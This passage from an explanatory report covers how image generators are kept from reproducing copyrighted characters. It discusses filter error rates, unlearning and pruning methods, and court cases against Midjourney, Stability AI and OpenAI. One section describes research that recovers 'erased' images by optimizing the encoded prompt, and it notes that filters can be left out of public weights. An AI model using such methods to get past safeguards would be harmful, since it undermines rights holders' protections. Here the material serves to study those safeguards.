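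An opt-in rule solves part of the problem by protecting characters that aren't on a list. But the software still has to recognize every character whose owner hasn't given permission, which is much harder than recognizing those on a list. Refusing anything that looks suspicious can reduce misses. About a week after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that Sora 2 was refusing requests for Steamboat Willie and Winnie the Pooh, which are in the public domain. Sora 2 also refused a request for Dracula in Paris, warning of "similarity to third-party content".

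Rights holders have pressured other companies too. TechRadar reports that a legal letter from Disney seems to have led Google to change how it handles prompts for Disney characters. Disney also sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter alleging that its video generator, Seedance 2.0, used Disney, Star Wars and Marvel characters without permission. ByteDance's response is less well documented than OpenAI's changes to Sora.

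### When the model changes or its weights are public

New image models come out often. *Deployment safety* lists separate system cards for OpenAI's Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6, all released between April and November 2026. A company can keep the same filter when it replaces a model, which is an advantage over changing the old model's weights, but the filter may not work as well on the new model's pictures.

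The combined checks on Images 2.0 caught 96.1% of rule-breaking pictures in standard mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode. The share of all test pictures that were unsafe and would have reached the user was still almost the same, at 0.9% and 0.8%, because thinking mode produced far fewer rule-breaking pictures. A filter's catch rate therefore depends on the model it is checking, and the company has to measure it again after each release. A better model might also draw minor characters that its predecessor couldn't, including some that the filter doesn't recognize.

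Blocking can't be enforced once the weights are public, because people who run the model on their own machines can leave the filter out. *InGuard* has the same limitation because it operates inside the generation process without changing the model's weights. Developers who plan to release their weights need a safeguard built into the weights, if one exists.

### What small error rates mean at scale

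Suppose that a service makes 10 million pictures a day and 1% of them show a character. Its output filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the 95% is within the range of OpenAI's combined catch rates for other content. The results for one day are:

| | Blocked | Shown to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with a character | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
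| Harmless pictures | 99,000 | 9,801,000 | 9,900,000 |

The filter lowers the share of shown pictures that contain a character from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. But 5,000 such pictures still get through every day, and slightly more than half of all blocks are mistakes. If only 0.1% of generated pictures contained a character, 500 would get through each day and the filter would block 99,900 harmless pictures, so more than nine in ten blocks would be mistakes.

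The company can make the filter stricter, but then it blocks more harmless pictures. If a stricter setting caught 99% of characters and wrongly blocked 5% of everything else, it would let through 1,000 characters instead of 5,000, but it would block 495,000 harmless pictures. For each additional character caught, it would block about 100 more harmless pictures. Current detectors may do worse than either setting. At the 9% false-positive rate reported for *COPYLENS*, the service would block 891,000 harmless pictures a day.

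The filter will probably miss obscure characters more often than famous ones. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 character pictures show famous characters, and the filter catches 99% of those. To catch 95% overall, it needs to catch only 59% of the remaining 10,000. It would then miss 900 pictures of famous characters and 4,100 of obscure ones. Users are unlikely to notice the obscure characters, so complaints would be a poor measure of how many pictures the filter missed.

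Real services can be much larger than the one in this example. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, or more than half a billion a day. At the error rates in the table, a service generating half a billion images a day would show 250,000 characters and block almost 5 million harmless images. Nobody has published the real rates for OpenAI's service, so these figures only indicate scale.

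### The case for blocking

The main advantage of blocking is speed. A company can add a character to a list or adjust a filter within days, as the quick change to Sora 2's policy suggests. Removing a character from the training data means finding all the relevant images and retraining the model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* suggests that OpenAI may have found blocking easier for this reason.

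Blocking also leaves the model's other abilities intact. A company can block images of Mario without making its model worse at drawing moustaches, red caps or other plumbers. If the filter makes too many mistakes, the company can relax or replace it, whereas a change to the weights may be harder to reverse.

An output filter also checks what the user would receive, which fits the view of Alkhatib and colleagues that outputs are what matter. It can catch characters that didn't come from the model's training. For example, a user might upload a picture of Mickey Mouse for editing, or a service with web search might find one online. The model might still produce a picture of him from these images after he had been removed from it, but a filter on the finished image could catch it.

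A company can also lift a block once it has a licence for the character. When OpenAI announced an agreement with Disney, it said it expected Sora and ChatGPT Images to start generating Disney characters in early 2026. If a company had removed its model's ability to draw Mickey Mouse, it would have to restore that ability before offering him under such a licence.

### The case against relying on it

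Refusals help users with generic prompts the least. If someone types "videogame, plumber" wanting an ordinary plumber, an output filter that detects Mario leaves them without a picture and perhaps without an explanation, even though they did nothing wrong. The service could try again with a different seed, but if the prompt produces Mario 95% of the time, as in the earlier illustration of guidance, it would need an average of 20 attempts to get anyone else. Prompt rewriting or *InGuard*'s changes to the encoded prompt could help, but both require identifying what to avoid.

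Even a good output filter only hides the model's tendency to draw Mario when asked for a plumber, without giving users more varied plumbers. A company that fixed the tendency itself would have fewer pictures to block and would waste less computing on pictures nobody sees. OpenAI's thinking mode produces fewer rule-breaking pictures, which shows that having fewer to block can make up for catching a smaller share of them.

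Blocking also lasts only as long as the company is willing to keep it in place. A company can lift a block once it has a licence, but it can just as easily lift one to attract users, as Warner Bros. Discovery alleges Midjourney did. A new product can also start with weaker rules and get stricter ones only after complaints, as Sora 2 did. Outsiders usually can't inspect the filters, so they have to repeat their tests after each release.

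## Removing the capability from the model

Filters and prompt changes leave a model able to draw Mario. To remove that ability, a developer can try to train a new model on different data or change the weights of an existing one.

### Removal and suppression

"Unlearning" can mean two different goals, which Bogen and colleagues call removal and suppression. Removal means eliminating the influence of particular training data on the model's weights. Nobody can look up an image in the weights and delete it, so the surest method is to train a new model without the image. Suppression means making certain outputs less likely, for example with output filters. Most of what researchers call unlearning for image generators is also suppression, because the methods adjust a finished model without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone.

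Suppressing a character in a model's outputs can leave the information in its weights, where a different input may bring it back. Deleting the character from the training data may not stop the model from generating it either, because models generalize from whatever data is left. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and still train on photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue might work, but the model would lose far more than Spider-Man. No fixed set of files defines a character, so somebody has to decide which images to remove.

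### Removing duplicates

Deduplication makes the smallest change to the training data. Software finds groups of near-identical images and keeps one from each, so the model loses little of value. The main work is finding the duplicates and, for an existing model, retraining. The evidence from full-size models is encouraging but hard to interpret. Webster found far fewer exact copies in Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates, but the new padding may explain much of that drop.

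Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, using LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that people train on a few images to add a style or subject to an existing model. To force memorization, they repeated 50 images 50 times each in the training data. Removing the duplicates lowered the average SSCD similarity to those images in all six combinations of dataset and model tested. But the average stayed above 0.5 every time, and for art images on Stable Diffusion XL it fell only from 0.79 to 0.73. The datasets were small, with about 800 images in one case, and models memorize small datasets even without duplicates.

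Deduplication also does little about characters, because thousands of different pictures of Mario aren't duplicates of one another.

### Leaving material out of training

To leave a character out of the training data, a developer has to find every image that shows it, and automatic searches miss some. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to build a training set of photographs without any art. Photographs often include art by accident, such as a tapestry on a wall. The researchers dropped images whose captions contained art-related words, then dropped others that CLIP matched to art-related terms. In manual checks of 10,000 images, 315 contained artwork before the filtering and 72 afterwards.

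The filtering therefore removed about three-quarters of the artwork. If it worked equally well on a character with 10,000 pictures in the training data, about 2,300 would remain. Verma and colleagues found that models start to imitate people and styles after a few hundred images, so a model could easily still learn the character. Leaving out a whole category also removes a lot of data. *Opt-In Art* estimates that about a third of the images in a collection used for Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork.

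Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, propose "selective learning", which keeps the images but tries to stop the model from learning part of what they show. One of their examples is Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. His picture gets a main caption, "a panda doing Kung Fu", and a forbidden caption that describes his distinctive features, such as his yellowish-brown shorts. For each caption, the software calculates a gradient, which lists how the model's error changes with each weight and so determines how training adjusts the weights. It then subtracts some of the overlap between the two:

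$$m' = m - \lambda\,\frac{m \cdot f}{f \cdot f}\,f$$

Here $m$ and $f$ are the gradients for the main and forbidden captions, and $m'$ is the result. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the overlap to subtract. The software rescales $m'$ to the length of $m$ before using it. Setting $\lambda = 1$ subtracts all of the overlap, so a very small training step doesn't make the model better at connecting the forbidden caption with the picture. The paper's mathematical guarantee depends on this.

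Training became unstable at $\lambda = 1$, so the researchers used 0.1. Suppose a model has only two weights, $m$ is (3, 4), and the forbidden gradient points along the second weight. At $\lambda = 1$, the result is (3, 0) before rescaling. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it is (3, 3.6) before rescaling and about (3.2, 3.84) after. The update keeps 96% of the forbidden part, so the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments.

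Selective learning reduced similarity to the training images much more in some tests than in others. When the researchers fine-tuned a Stable Diffusion 3.5 model on 2,413 video frames, adding selective learning to existing safeguards lowered the average similarity to those frames from 0.62 to 0.22. In tests with a single training image, it fell only from 0.73 to 0.67. These scores don't measure whether viewers would still recognize a character like Po. Because the model had already finished its general training, the method could limit only what the model learned from the new images. The extra gradient roughly doubles the computing for each sensitive image, and someone still has to specify what is forbidden.

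### Training only on licensed images

A developer who trains only on openly licensed images doesn't need a list of forbidden characters. For *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) collected about 70 million images from the photo site Flickr with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work under certain conditions. About 25 million of the images can be used commercially. Most of the 70 million had no useful caption, so the researchers used the captioning model BLIP-2 to write new ones.

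The supplement to *CommonCanvas* (2024) estimates that training a model the size of Stable Diffusion 2 costs about $40,000 with the researchers' optimizations and $90,000 to $140,000 without them. People preferred pictures from the smaller CommonCanvas models to Stable Diffusion 2's 37–38% of the time. For the largest model, there was no statistically significant difference. The models did worse on faces and paintings. Stable Diffusion 2 is an old model, so these results don't show that licensed images are enough to match current ones.

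The CommonCanvas models still drew lookalikes of famous characters. "Ice princess" produced a figure that closely resembled Elsa from *Frozen*, and "a teenage wizard with round glasses" produced a likeness of Harry Potter. The wizard prompt is indirect, but someone making a party invitation could easily type "ice princess". Gokaslan and colleagues judged by eye that their model's pictures resembled the characters less than Stable Diffusion 2's did. They show only a few examples and don't report how often the models drew lookalikes.

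Alkhatib and colleagues later published more pictures from CommonCanvas-XL-C, a larger version trained on the commercially usable images. There are two pictures each of SpongeBob, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. Every prompt named the character, the seeds varied, and the guidance scales ranged from 10 to 20, compared with 7.5 in Hoag and colleagues' tests. The researchers don't report how many pictures they generated, and they seem to have selected good examples. The pictures show that the model can draw these characters on request, but not how often it does so or whether generic prompts have the same effect. On the model's download page, common-canvas' *CommonCanvas-XL-C*, the developers say the model does worse on certain proper nouns and call this "a feature not a bug".

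### Whether photographs explain the characters

Alkhatib and colleagues use these pictures to argue that a model can reproduce material it never trained on. They say in the main text that the SpongeBob imagery was absent from the training data, but they also show a training photograph of each of the five characters. The photographs for SpongeBob and Iron Man have censor bars, presumably to hide a face, so they may show people in costume. In the appendix, they say more cautiously that the model "plausibly" generalized from such photographs. Bogen and colleagues had already given this explanation for Mickey Mouse, whom CommonCanvas could have learned from personal photographs taken at places like Disney World. Tourists can release such photographs under an open licence, and a model trained on them can still learn what Mickey looks like.

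The model had therefore seen all five characters, so the pictures aren't evidence that a model can invent a character it has never seen. It most likely learned the characters from costumes, toys and murals in the photographs, but nobody seems to have tested this by removing those photographs and retraining.

Other parts of the system may have helped. BLIP-2 was trained on web images, and the supplement to *CommonCanvas* includes a BLIP-2 caption that reads "an image of elsa from frozen". Such captions would connect a character's name with its appearance even if the photographer never named the character. Gokaslan and colleagues also used a text encoder trained on web data. It may convert "SpongeBob" into numbers similar to those for "yellow cartoon sponge", which would let the image network draw some of his features without training on a picture of him.

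To settle the question, a researcher could remove every photograph that shows any of the characters, retrain the model, and count how often the original and retrained models draw them. The comparison would need many generated pictures, because two models trained on the same data can respond differently to the same prompt. Until somebody does this, a developer who wants to exclude SpongeBob has to look for him in ordinary photographs as well as in stills from the cartoon.

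### Changing a finished model

Retraining after every complaint would be slow and expensive, so researchers have developed ways to edit the weights of a finished model. In concept erasure, a developer trains the model a little further until a character's name no longer produces the character. In pruning, software finds the small number of weights that seem most responsible for reproducing a memorized image and sets them to zero.

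*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that such changes can leave the material in place. It tests two pruning methods, NeMo and Wanda, on images known to be memorized by Stable Diffusion 1.4. An image counted as still memorized if at least one of ten generated pictures had an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7. With the original captions, the share of memorized images fell from 98% to 20% after NeMo and to zero after Wanda.

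The researchers then looked for other inputs that would bring the images back. They didn't change the wording of the prompts. Instead, they repeatedly adjusted the numbers that the text encoder produces:

$$y_{i+1} = y_i - \eta\,\nabla_{y}\,\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{mem}}, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the encoded prompt after $i$ adjustments, $x_{\text{mem}}$ is the memorized image, $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error when it predicts the noise added to that image, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each adjustment makes the encoded prompt better at guiding the model to the image. The table shows how many images the model could still reproduce after 50 adjustments:

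| Change to the model | Images still recoverable |
|---|---|
| NeMo (pruning) | 99% |
| ESD (concept erasure) | 98% |
| Concept Ablation (concept erasure) | 97% |
| Wanda (pruning) | 72% |
| SISS (unlearning of single images) | 39% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning, the researchers' own method | 2% |

Most of the recovered images must have been in the model's weights, because 50 adjustments to the encoded prompt brought out at most 2% of images that the model hadn't memorized. A longer search can put an image into the encoded prompt instead of finding it in the model. With more than 500 adjustments, the researchers could make the model reproduce arbitrary images.

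UnlearnDiffAtk, a weaker attack for bringing back erased concepts, failed to recover the images after pruning. A developer who relied on it might have wrongly concluded that pruning had removed them.

The concept-erasure results show that erasure can leave particular photographs recoverable, but they don't measure whether the model generates erased characters again. They are weaker evidence against these methods than they look, because the methods target broad concepts rather than single images.

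### How widely a memory is spread

Pruning relies on a few weights holding each memorized image, but Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorization is more widely spread. For one image, they searched from 100 random starting points for inputs that would reproduce it, and every search found one. These inputs were widely scattered, and the network's activations differed between them about as much as between prompts for different images. When the researchers used each input separately to choose which weights to prune, they often got different weights. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% removed the memorized images but badly damaged the model's other pictures.

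This is good evidence against trying to locate a memory by observing which neurons respond to one prompt. It is weaker evidence that no part of the network stores the image, because the researchers compared activations only at the first denoising step. Different inputs could produce different activations at that step and still use the same weights later. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* found that suppressing a few heads greatly reduces copying from known prompts. That could be true whether or not some part of the network stores the image, since those heads may usually help produce the image without storing it.

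Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted all the weights in their own method. They repeatedly searched for inputs that brought back each memorized image, then trained the model to respond with substitute pictures that had similar content and style but different details. After five passes through the data, a new search recovered only one heavily duplicated image. Picture quality improved slightly on a standard measure. On Stable Diffusion 2, 6% of the images remained recoverable, compared with 53% after Wanda and all of them after NeMo.

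This method needs a list of memorized images, and one kind of search might miss images that another would find. The method also wouldn't stop a model from drawing a character, because a suitable substitute for a memorized image of Mario is a different picture of Mario.

### Filtering add-ons without their training data

Yu and colleagues take a different approach with BAF, which edits a LoRA without its training images or a list of what it memorized. BAF splits the LoRA's weight changes into separate components, called channels, and checks how well each one fits the main directions in the original model's weights:

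$$a_i = \|P_L u_i\|^2 \, \|P_R v_i\|^2$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the output and input directions of channel $i$. $P_L$ and $P_R$ keep only the parts of these directions that lie within the original model's main directions. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. The strict version deletes every channel that fits worse than a random one would on average. For example, if a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs and the main directions cover 50 of each, the cut-off is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A channel with 90% of its output direction and 80% of its input direction inside the main directions scores 0.72 and stays. If those shares are 40% and 50%, the channel scores 0.20 and BAF deletes it.

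The idea is that useful new skills build on what the model already knows, while a memorized picture needs unusual directions of its own. The table compares the average SSCD similarity to the repeated training images:

| LoRA's training images and base model | No remedy | Duplicates removed | Strict BAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Pokémon, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
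| Celebrity faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Celebrity faces, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Art, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Art, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

BAF did better than deduplication in five of the six cases and requires no retraining, but four of its six averages are still above 0.5.

The researchers also tried BAF on 20 LoRAs that people had shared online, including some for the anime characters Goku and Frieren. Ten raters compared it with four methods that change the sampling or the prompt, and judged BAF the best at suppressing the protected material in every case. The comparison didn't measure how often viewers could still recognize Goku. Yu and colleagues also want BAF to preserve a LoRA's "character design" while removing near-exact copies, and a filter that did exactly that would leave Goku recognizable.

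BAF's success does not necessarily contradict *Finding Dori*, because the two studies looked for different things. A direction can involve many weights, so a memory can occupy a separate direction without being confined to a few neurons. A LoRA is also much easier to take apart because its changes are separate from the original model. BAF's similarity scores come from ordinary prompts, so a search like the one in *Finding Dori* might still recover some of the images.

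### Guaranteed limits on outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues think researchers should stop judging unlearning by how closely a model's weights match those of one retrained without the data, because models with similar weights can behave differently. In one experiment, they flipped the signs of some first-layer weights in five image classifiers. This changed each model's weights by no more than 2% overall, but accuracy fell by 12 to 82 percentage points. They also cite a mathematical result showing that a company could fabricate a training record that appears to prove it never used somebody's data.

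They propose a definition with two conditions on outputs:

$$\mathbb{P}_r(a = 1) \ge 1 - \alpha \qquad\qquad \mathbb{P}_f(a = 0) \ge \beta$$

- $a$ is 1 if an output passes a chosen test and 0 if it fails.
- $\mathbb{P}_r$ is the probability over requests for material that the model should keep.
- $\mathbb{P}_f$ is the probability over requests for material that it should forget.
- $\alpha$ is the highest failure rate allowed on the material to keep, and $\beta$ is the lowest failure rate required on the material to forget.

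Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's ability to generate Mario and sets $\alpha$ to 0.05 and $\beta$ to 0.99. If the test is whether the picture shows what the user asked for, at least 95% of other requests must succeed, and at most 1% of requests for Mario may produce him. Because the second condition requires requests for Mario to fail the test, a test for whether pictures avoid infringing copyright would require at least 99% of those pictures to infringe it. Generic prompts such as "videogame, plumber" belong under the first condition because the user should still get a plumber, but the test would have to count a picture of Mario as a failure.

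Even a guaranteed limit allows some reproductions. Alkhatib and colleagues mention 5% as a possible limit for harmful or infringing content. If each request for Mario had an independent 5% chance of producing him, a user who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting him at least once.

The definition lets a developer meet the limits by any method, including filters, changes to the weights and retraining. To certify that the system meets them, the developer tests it on a sample of requests and uses statistics to bound the failure rate. This works only if later requests resemble the sample. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when people deliberately look for forgotten material. They call this problem, known as calibration shift, "substantive but methodologically manageable" and point to statistical methods that account for it.

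Those methods help most when the developer can estimate how requests will change, which is difficult when an attacker chooses them. In the pruning experiment, Wanda reduced copying to zero on the original captions, so a test on similar captions could have certified a very low copying rate, even though the search then recovered 72% of the images.

How much this matters depends on who has the weights. The search needs access to the model's internal calculations, which users of a hosted service don't have, so a tested limit on outputs covers what most of them will see. If the weights are public, anyone with enough skill can run the search, and a limit measured on ordinary prompts offers little protection. Alkhatib and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they also want research on preventing people from reconstructing training images from the weights.

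### How long removal lasts

Removal can meet some of the stability criteria for blocking better than a filter does. If a model never learned a character, new wording won't bring it out. Concept erasure is less reliable, because a model trained not to respond to "Mario" may still produce him from other prompts. Alkhatib and colleagues give the example of a language model altered to forget the Harry Potter books. When asked about a magical sport played on broomsticks in an unnamed fantasy series, it answered "Quaffle", the name of a ball from the books.

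Exclusion and erasure are both difficult for unlisted characters, because a developer has to know about a character to remove it. A detector that searches the training data will probably miss obscure characters, just as an output filter does. Licensed-only training needs no list. It might protect a little-known illustrator better than a famous studio, because licensed photos are less likely to show her characters than Mickey Mouse, which millions of tourists photograph.

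Developers can reuse a cleaned dataset for the next model, but edits to one model's weights don't carry over, so they have to repeat the edits and the tests with each release. At high volume, removal has the advantage of not wrongly blocking individual harmless pictures, though it may make the model worse at related subjects.

The strongest reason to remove a capability is that people who download the weights can't simply switch the removal off, as they can with a filter. They can, however, teach the model the character again with a LoRA, a small add-on that needs only a few reference images to train. According to Yu and colleagues, sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai already host hundreds of thousands of LoRAs. Someone who wants Mario can therefore get him back with a small download. The removal still benefits users who never install such an add-on, including most people who type "videogame,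 plumber" and just want a plumber.

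## What reproduction means in law

Courts haven't settled whether a company may legally leave Mario in its model and only block him in the output. They also ask different questions than researchers do, so a high measured rate of reproduction doesn't by itself prove infringement.

### From a test result to infringement

To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright owner has to show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts the law protects. Anyone may draw a plumber with a moustache, so a court would ask whether the picture also reproduces the combination of features that makes Mario distinctive.

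A detector's positive result is relevant because US courts base their comparison of an original and an alleged copy partly on how an ordinary viewer would see them. But people can recognize things that copyright doesn't protect, such as the version of Mickey Mouse in *Steamboat Willie*, which is in the public domain. Celebrities' faces and company logos mainly raise questions under publicity rights and trade mark law. Hoag and colleagues' occurrence rates combine all of these, so they aren't infringement rates. Even a substantially similar picture can be lawful under fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying, such as for parody.

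A near-exact copy is strong evidence of copying because it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But it is evidence only about that picture, so Carlini objects to lawyers citing his extraction study on behalf of other plaintiffs.

Ignorance is generally no defence to copyright infringement. In 1976, a US court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed an earlier song, even though the judge accepted that he had copied it subconsciously. Someone who types "videogame, plumber" and prints the result on T-shirts could likewise be liable without having recognized Mario. If they had no reason to know they were infringing, a court can lower the minimum statutory damages from $750 to $200 per work. People who independently create something similar don't infringe, but that defence would be hard to make for a picture from a model trained on images of the character.

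### Characters and the "Snoopy problem"

US law can protect a character separately from any one picture. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, the federal appeals court that covers California set three conditions. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognizable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. A new pose or background therefore doesn't make a picture of Batman lawful.

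In *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023), law professor Matthew Sag explains why copyrighted characters are especially difficult for generative models. He calls this the "Snoopy problem", after the dog in the comic strip *Peanuts*. A model trained on many pictures of coffee mugs learns the features they share, which nobody owns. It also learns the features shared by many pictures of Snoopy, but the copyright in the character covers roughly those features. Sag concludes that the more abstractly the law protects a work, the more likely a model is to copy it.

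The usual defence of image generators is that they learn general patterns and don't store pictures. If Sag is right, that defence is weakest for characters, because a new picture of Snoopy can infringe copyright even if it doesn't copy an existing one.

### Style

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or a method of working. A picture of a new subject in an illustrator's style therefore usually doesn't infringe her copyright.

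Style can still matter in a lawsuit. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a US judge ruled that a film poster infringed the copyright in a *New Yorker* cover by Saul Steinberg, and treated style as one ingredient of expression. But the poster also copied particular buildings and the layout. The ruling therefore supports Sobel's objection to the slogan that nobody can copyright style, but it does not give artists general control over their styles.

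A high style-similarity score would be weak evidence of infringement unless the picture also copied specific elements of an identifiable work. A picture of a girl in a meadow in Studio Ghibli's soft colours is probably lawful, but adding Totoro could infringe the copyright in that character.

### The studios' case against Midjourney

The largest test of these rules for image generators is a case against Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles. Disney and Universal began it in June 2025 with their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), and the court later joined Warner Bros. Discovery's lawsuit to it. Direct infringement means that Midjourney itself made or displayed the copies. Secondary infringement would make it responsible for its users' infringement.

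Most of the prompts in the complaint name a character or film. Disney and Universal also allege that the prompt "Superhero fight scene" returned Spider-Man, and they repeat several of Marcus and Southen's results, including one in which the indirect prompt "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" returned the Minions.

The studios also allege that Midjourney chose not to use available safeguards. They argue that since it already blocks some requests for violence and nudity, it could also refuse prompts for their characters and screen the finished pictures, as other services do. They say they asked for such measures before suing and that Midjourney ignored their requests.

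In its answer to the complaint, Midjourney (2025) admits that it limits violence and nudity but denies wrongdoing. It argues that training is fair use and that its model makes each image from scratch instead of retrieving a stored one. It describes the service as a tool that creates images only at its users' direction, and says its terms forbid infringement. It argues that it can't know whether a picture infringes without notice from the copyright owner and information about how the picture is used, since fan art and social commentary may be lawful.

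Generic prompts weaken the argument that users direct the output, because someone who types "Superhero fight scene" hasn't asked for Spider-Man. They may also complicate the studios' secondary infringement claim, which requires that users infringe. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a court dismissed such claims in a case about song lyrics because the publishers alleged only that unidentified users might prompt the model for lyrics. The court let them amend the claims.

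### The attempt to narrow the case

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* that an internet provider wasn't liable merely for knowing that customers used its service to infringe. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that contributory infringement, a form of liability for someone else's infringement, now requires intent. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

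Midjourney asked the court in July to reject the studios' contributory claim on this basis. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney argued the studios don't allege it affirmatively encouraged infringement. The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They had alleged in their complaint that Midjourney advertises its ability to copy their characters by displaying users' pictures of those characters on its website.

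The motion was still pending in October 2026. Even if Midjourney wins it, the direct infringement claim remains, and that claim doesn't depend on intent.

In May 2026, another judge in the same federal district refused to dismiss the studios' similar lawsuit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026), the judge found it plausible that generating near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters was both direct and secondary infringement. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that MiniMax infringed.

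### What the evidence could show

The Midjourney case could produce much better data than outside testers have had. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) describes two orders under which Midjourney must hand over random samples of users' prompts and the resulting pictures. For each character or group of characters, a keyword search finds the relevant requests, and Midjourney produces 385 of them. That number comes from the standard formula for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence:

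$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

A proportion of 0.5 requires the largest sample. Midjourney must also list every request the search found, so the studios can check that it drew the sample correctly.

Experts may use the samples to estimate how many prompts produced a character, but both sides can still dispute whether any picture infringes. The samples may also reveal little about unintended reproduction. For example, if the keywords for Spider-Man are mostly his names, the search will miss prompts like "Superhero fight scene" that don't name him.

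The studios' own tests can't supply the missing rate. In June 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin let the studios withhold the prompts they had tried but not used in their complaints, because those prompts reveal their lawyers' thinking. Tushnet objects in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026) that this makes it harder to learn how difficult it was to get the pictures. The judge considered the unused prompts very few compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. He also noted that Midjourney could search its own records for the subscriber prompts.

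On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Richlin approved an agreement on training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that Midjourney must copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with their captions, into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. Someone at Midjourney must also declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing.

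With this data, the experts could search for the sources of near-exact copies. They could also check how often captions with words like "superhero" accompany pictures of Spider-Man, which would help explain why a generic prompt produces images of him. The order concerns only access to evidence, not infringement.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

The studios allege that Midjourney's model itself contains copies of their works, separate from any pictures it generates. No US court has yet decided that question in their case, but two European courts reached different conclusions about other models in November 2025.

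*Getty Images v Stability AI* was an English High Court case about Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples. The remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

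The judge accepted that a model can count as an "article" under the relevant law even though it is intangible. But she found that Stable Diffusion contained no infringing copies of Getty's works, according to the law firm CMS. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point "both novel and important". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists the appeal as pending.

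A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case about the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, argued that OpenAI's language models had memorized the lyrics and returned them in response to simple prompts. The court held that the memorized lyrics were reproductions inside the model, and that the outputs also infringed copyright. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court refused to apply the European exception for text and data mining because keeping the lyrics in the trained model served no mining purpose. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to MME (2026).

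| | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Photographs | Nine song lyrics |
| Evidence of memorization | Apparently no near-exact copy of a Getty photograph | Lyrics returned for simple prompts |
| Is the model a copy? | No | Yes, of the memorized lyrics |
| Who appealed | Getty | OpenAI |

The evidence partly explains the difference. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* notes that Getty does not seem to have shown clearly memorized outputs. A later court could decide that a model contains copies of only the training works it can reproduce almost exactly, which would fit Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization. But the English judge's reasoning about what a model stores was more general, so better evidence might not have changed her decision.

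*Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects to the Munich ruling, arguing that rare, unintentional memorization could qualify for a European exception for incidental inclusion, which the court rejected. That argument would be less convincing for a model that draws Mario whenever someone asks for a plumber.

Neither ruling covers a character in a new pose. Nintendo could still argue that a model's weights contain Mario, even if they hold no particular picture of him, because US law's definition of a copy includes objects from which a machine can reproduce a work.

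### What an output filter is worth

If a model isn't a copy, a company's legal risk after training comes mainly from the pictures the model generates. A filter that withholds most pictures of Mario then removes most of that risk, although the company may still be liable for the pictures the filter misses. Getty's decision to drop its output claim illustrates how blocking can help.

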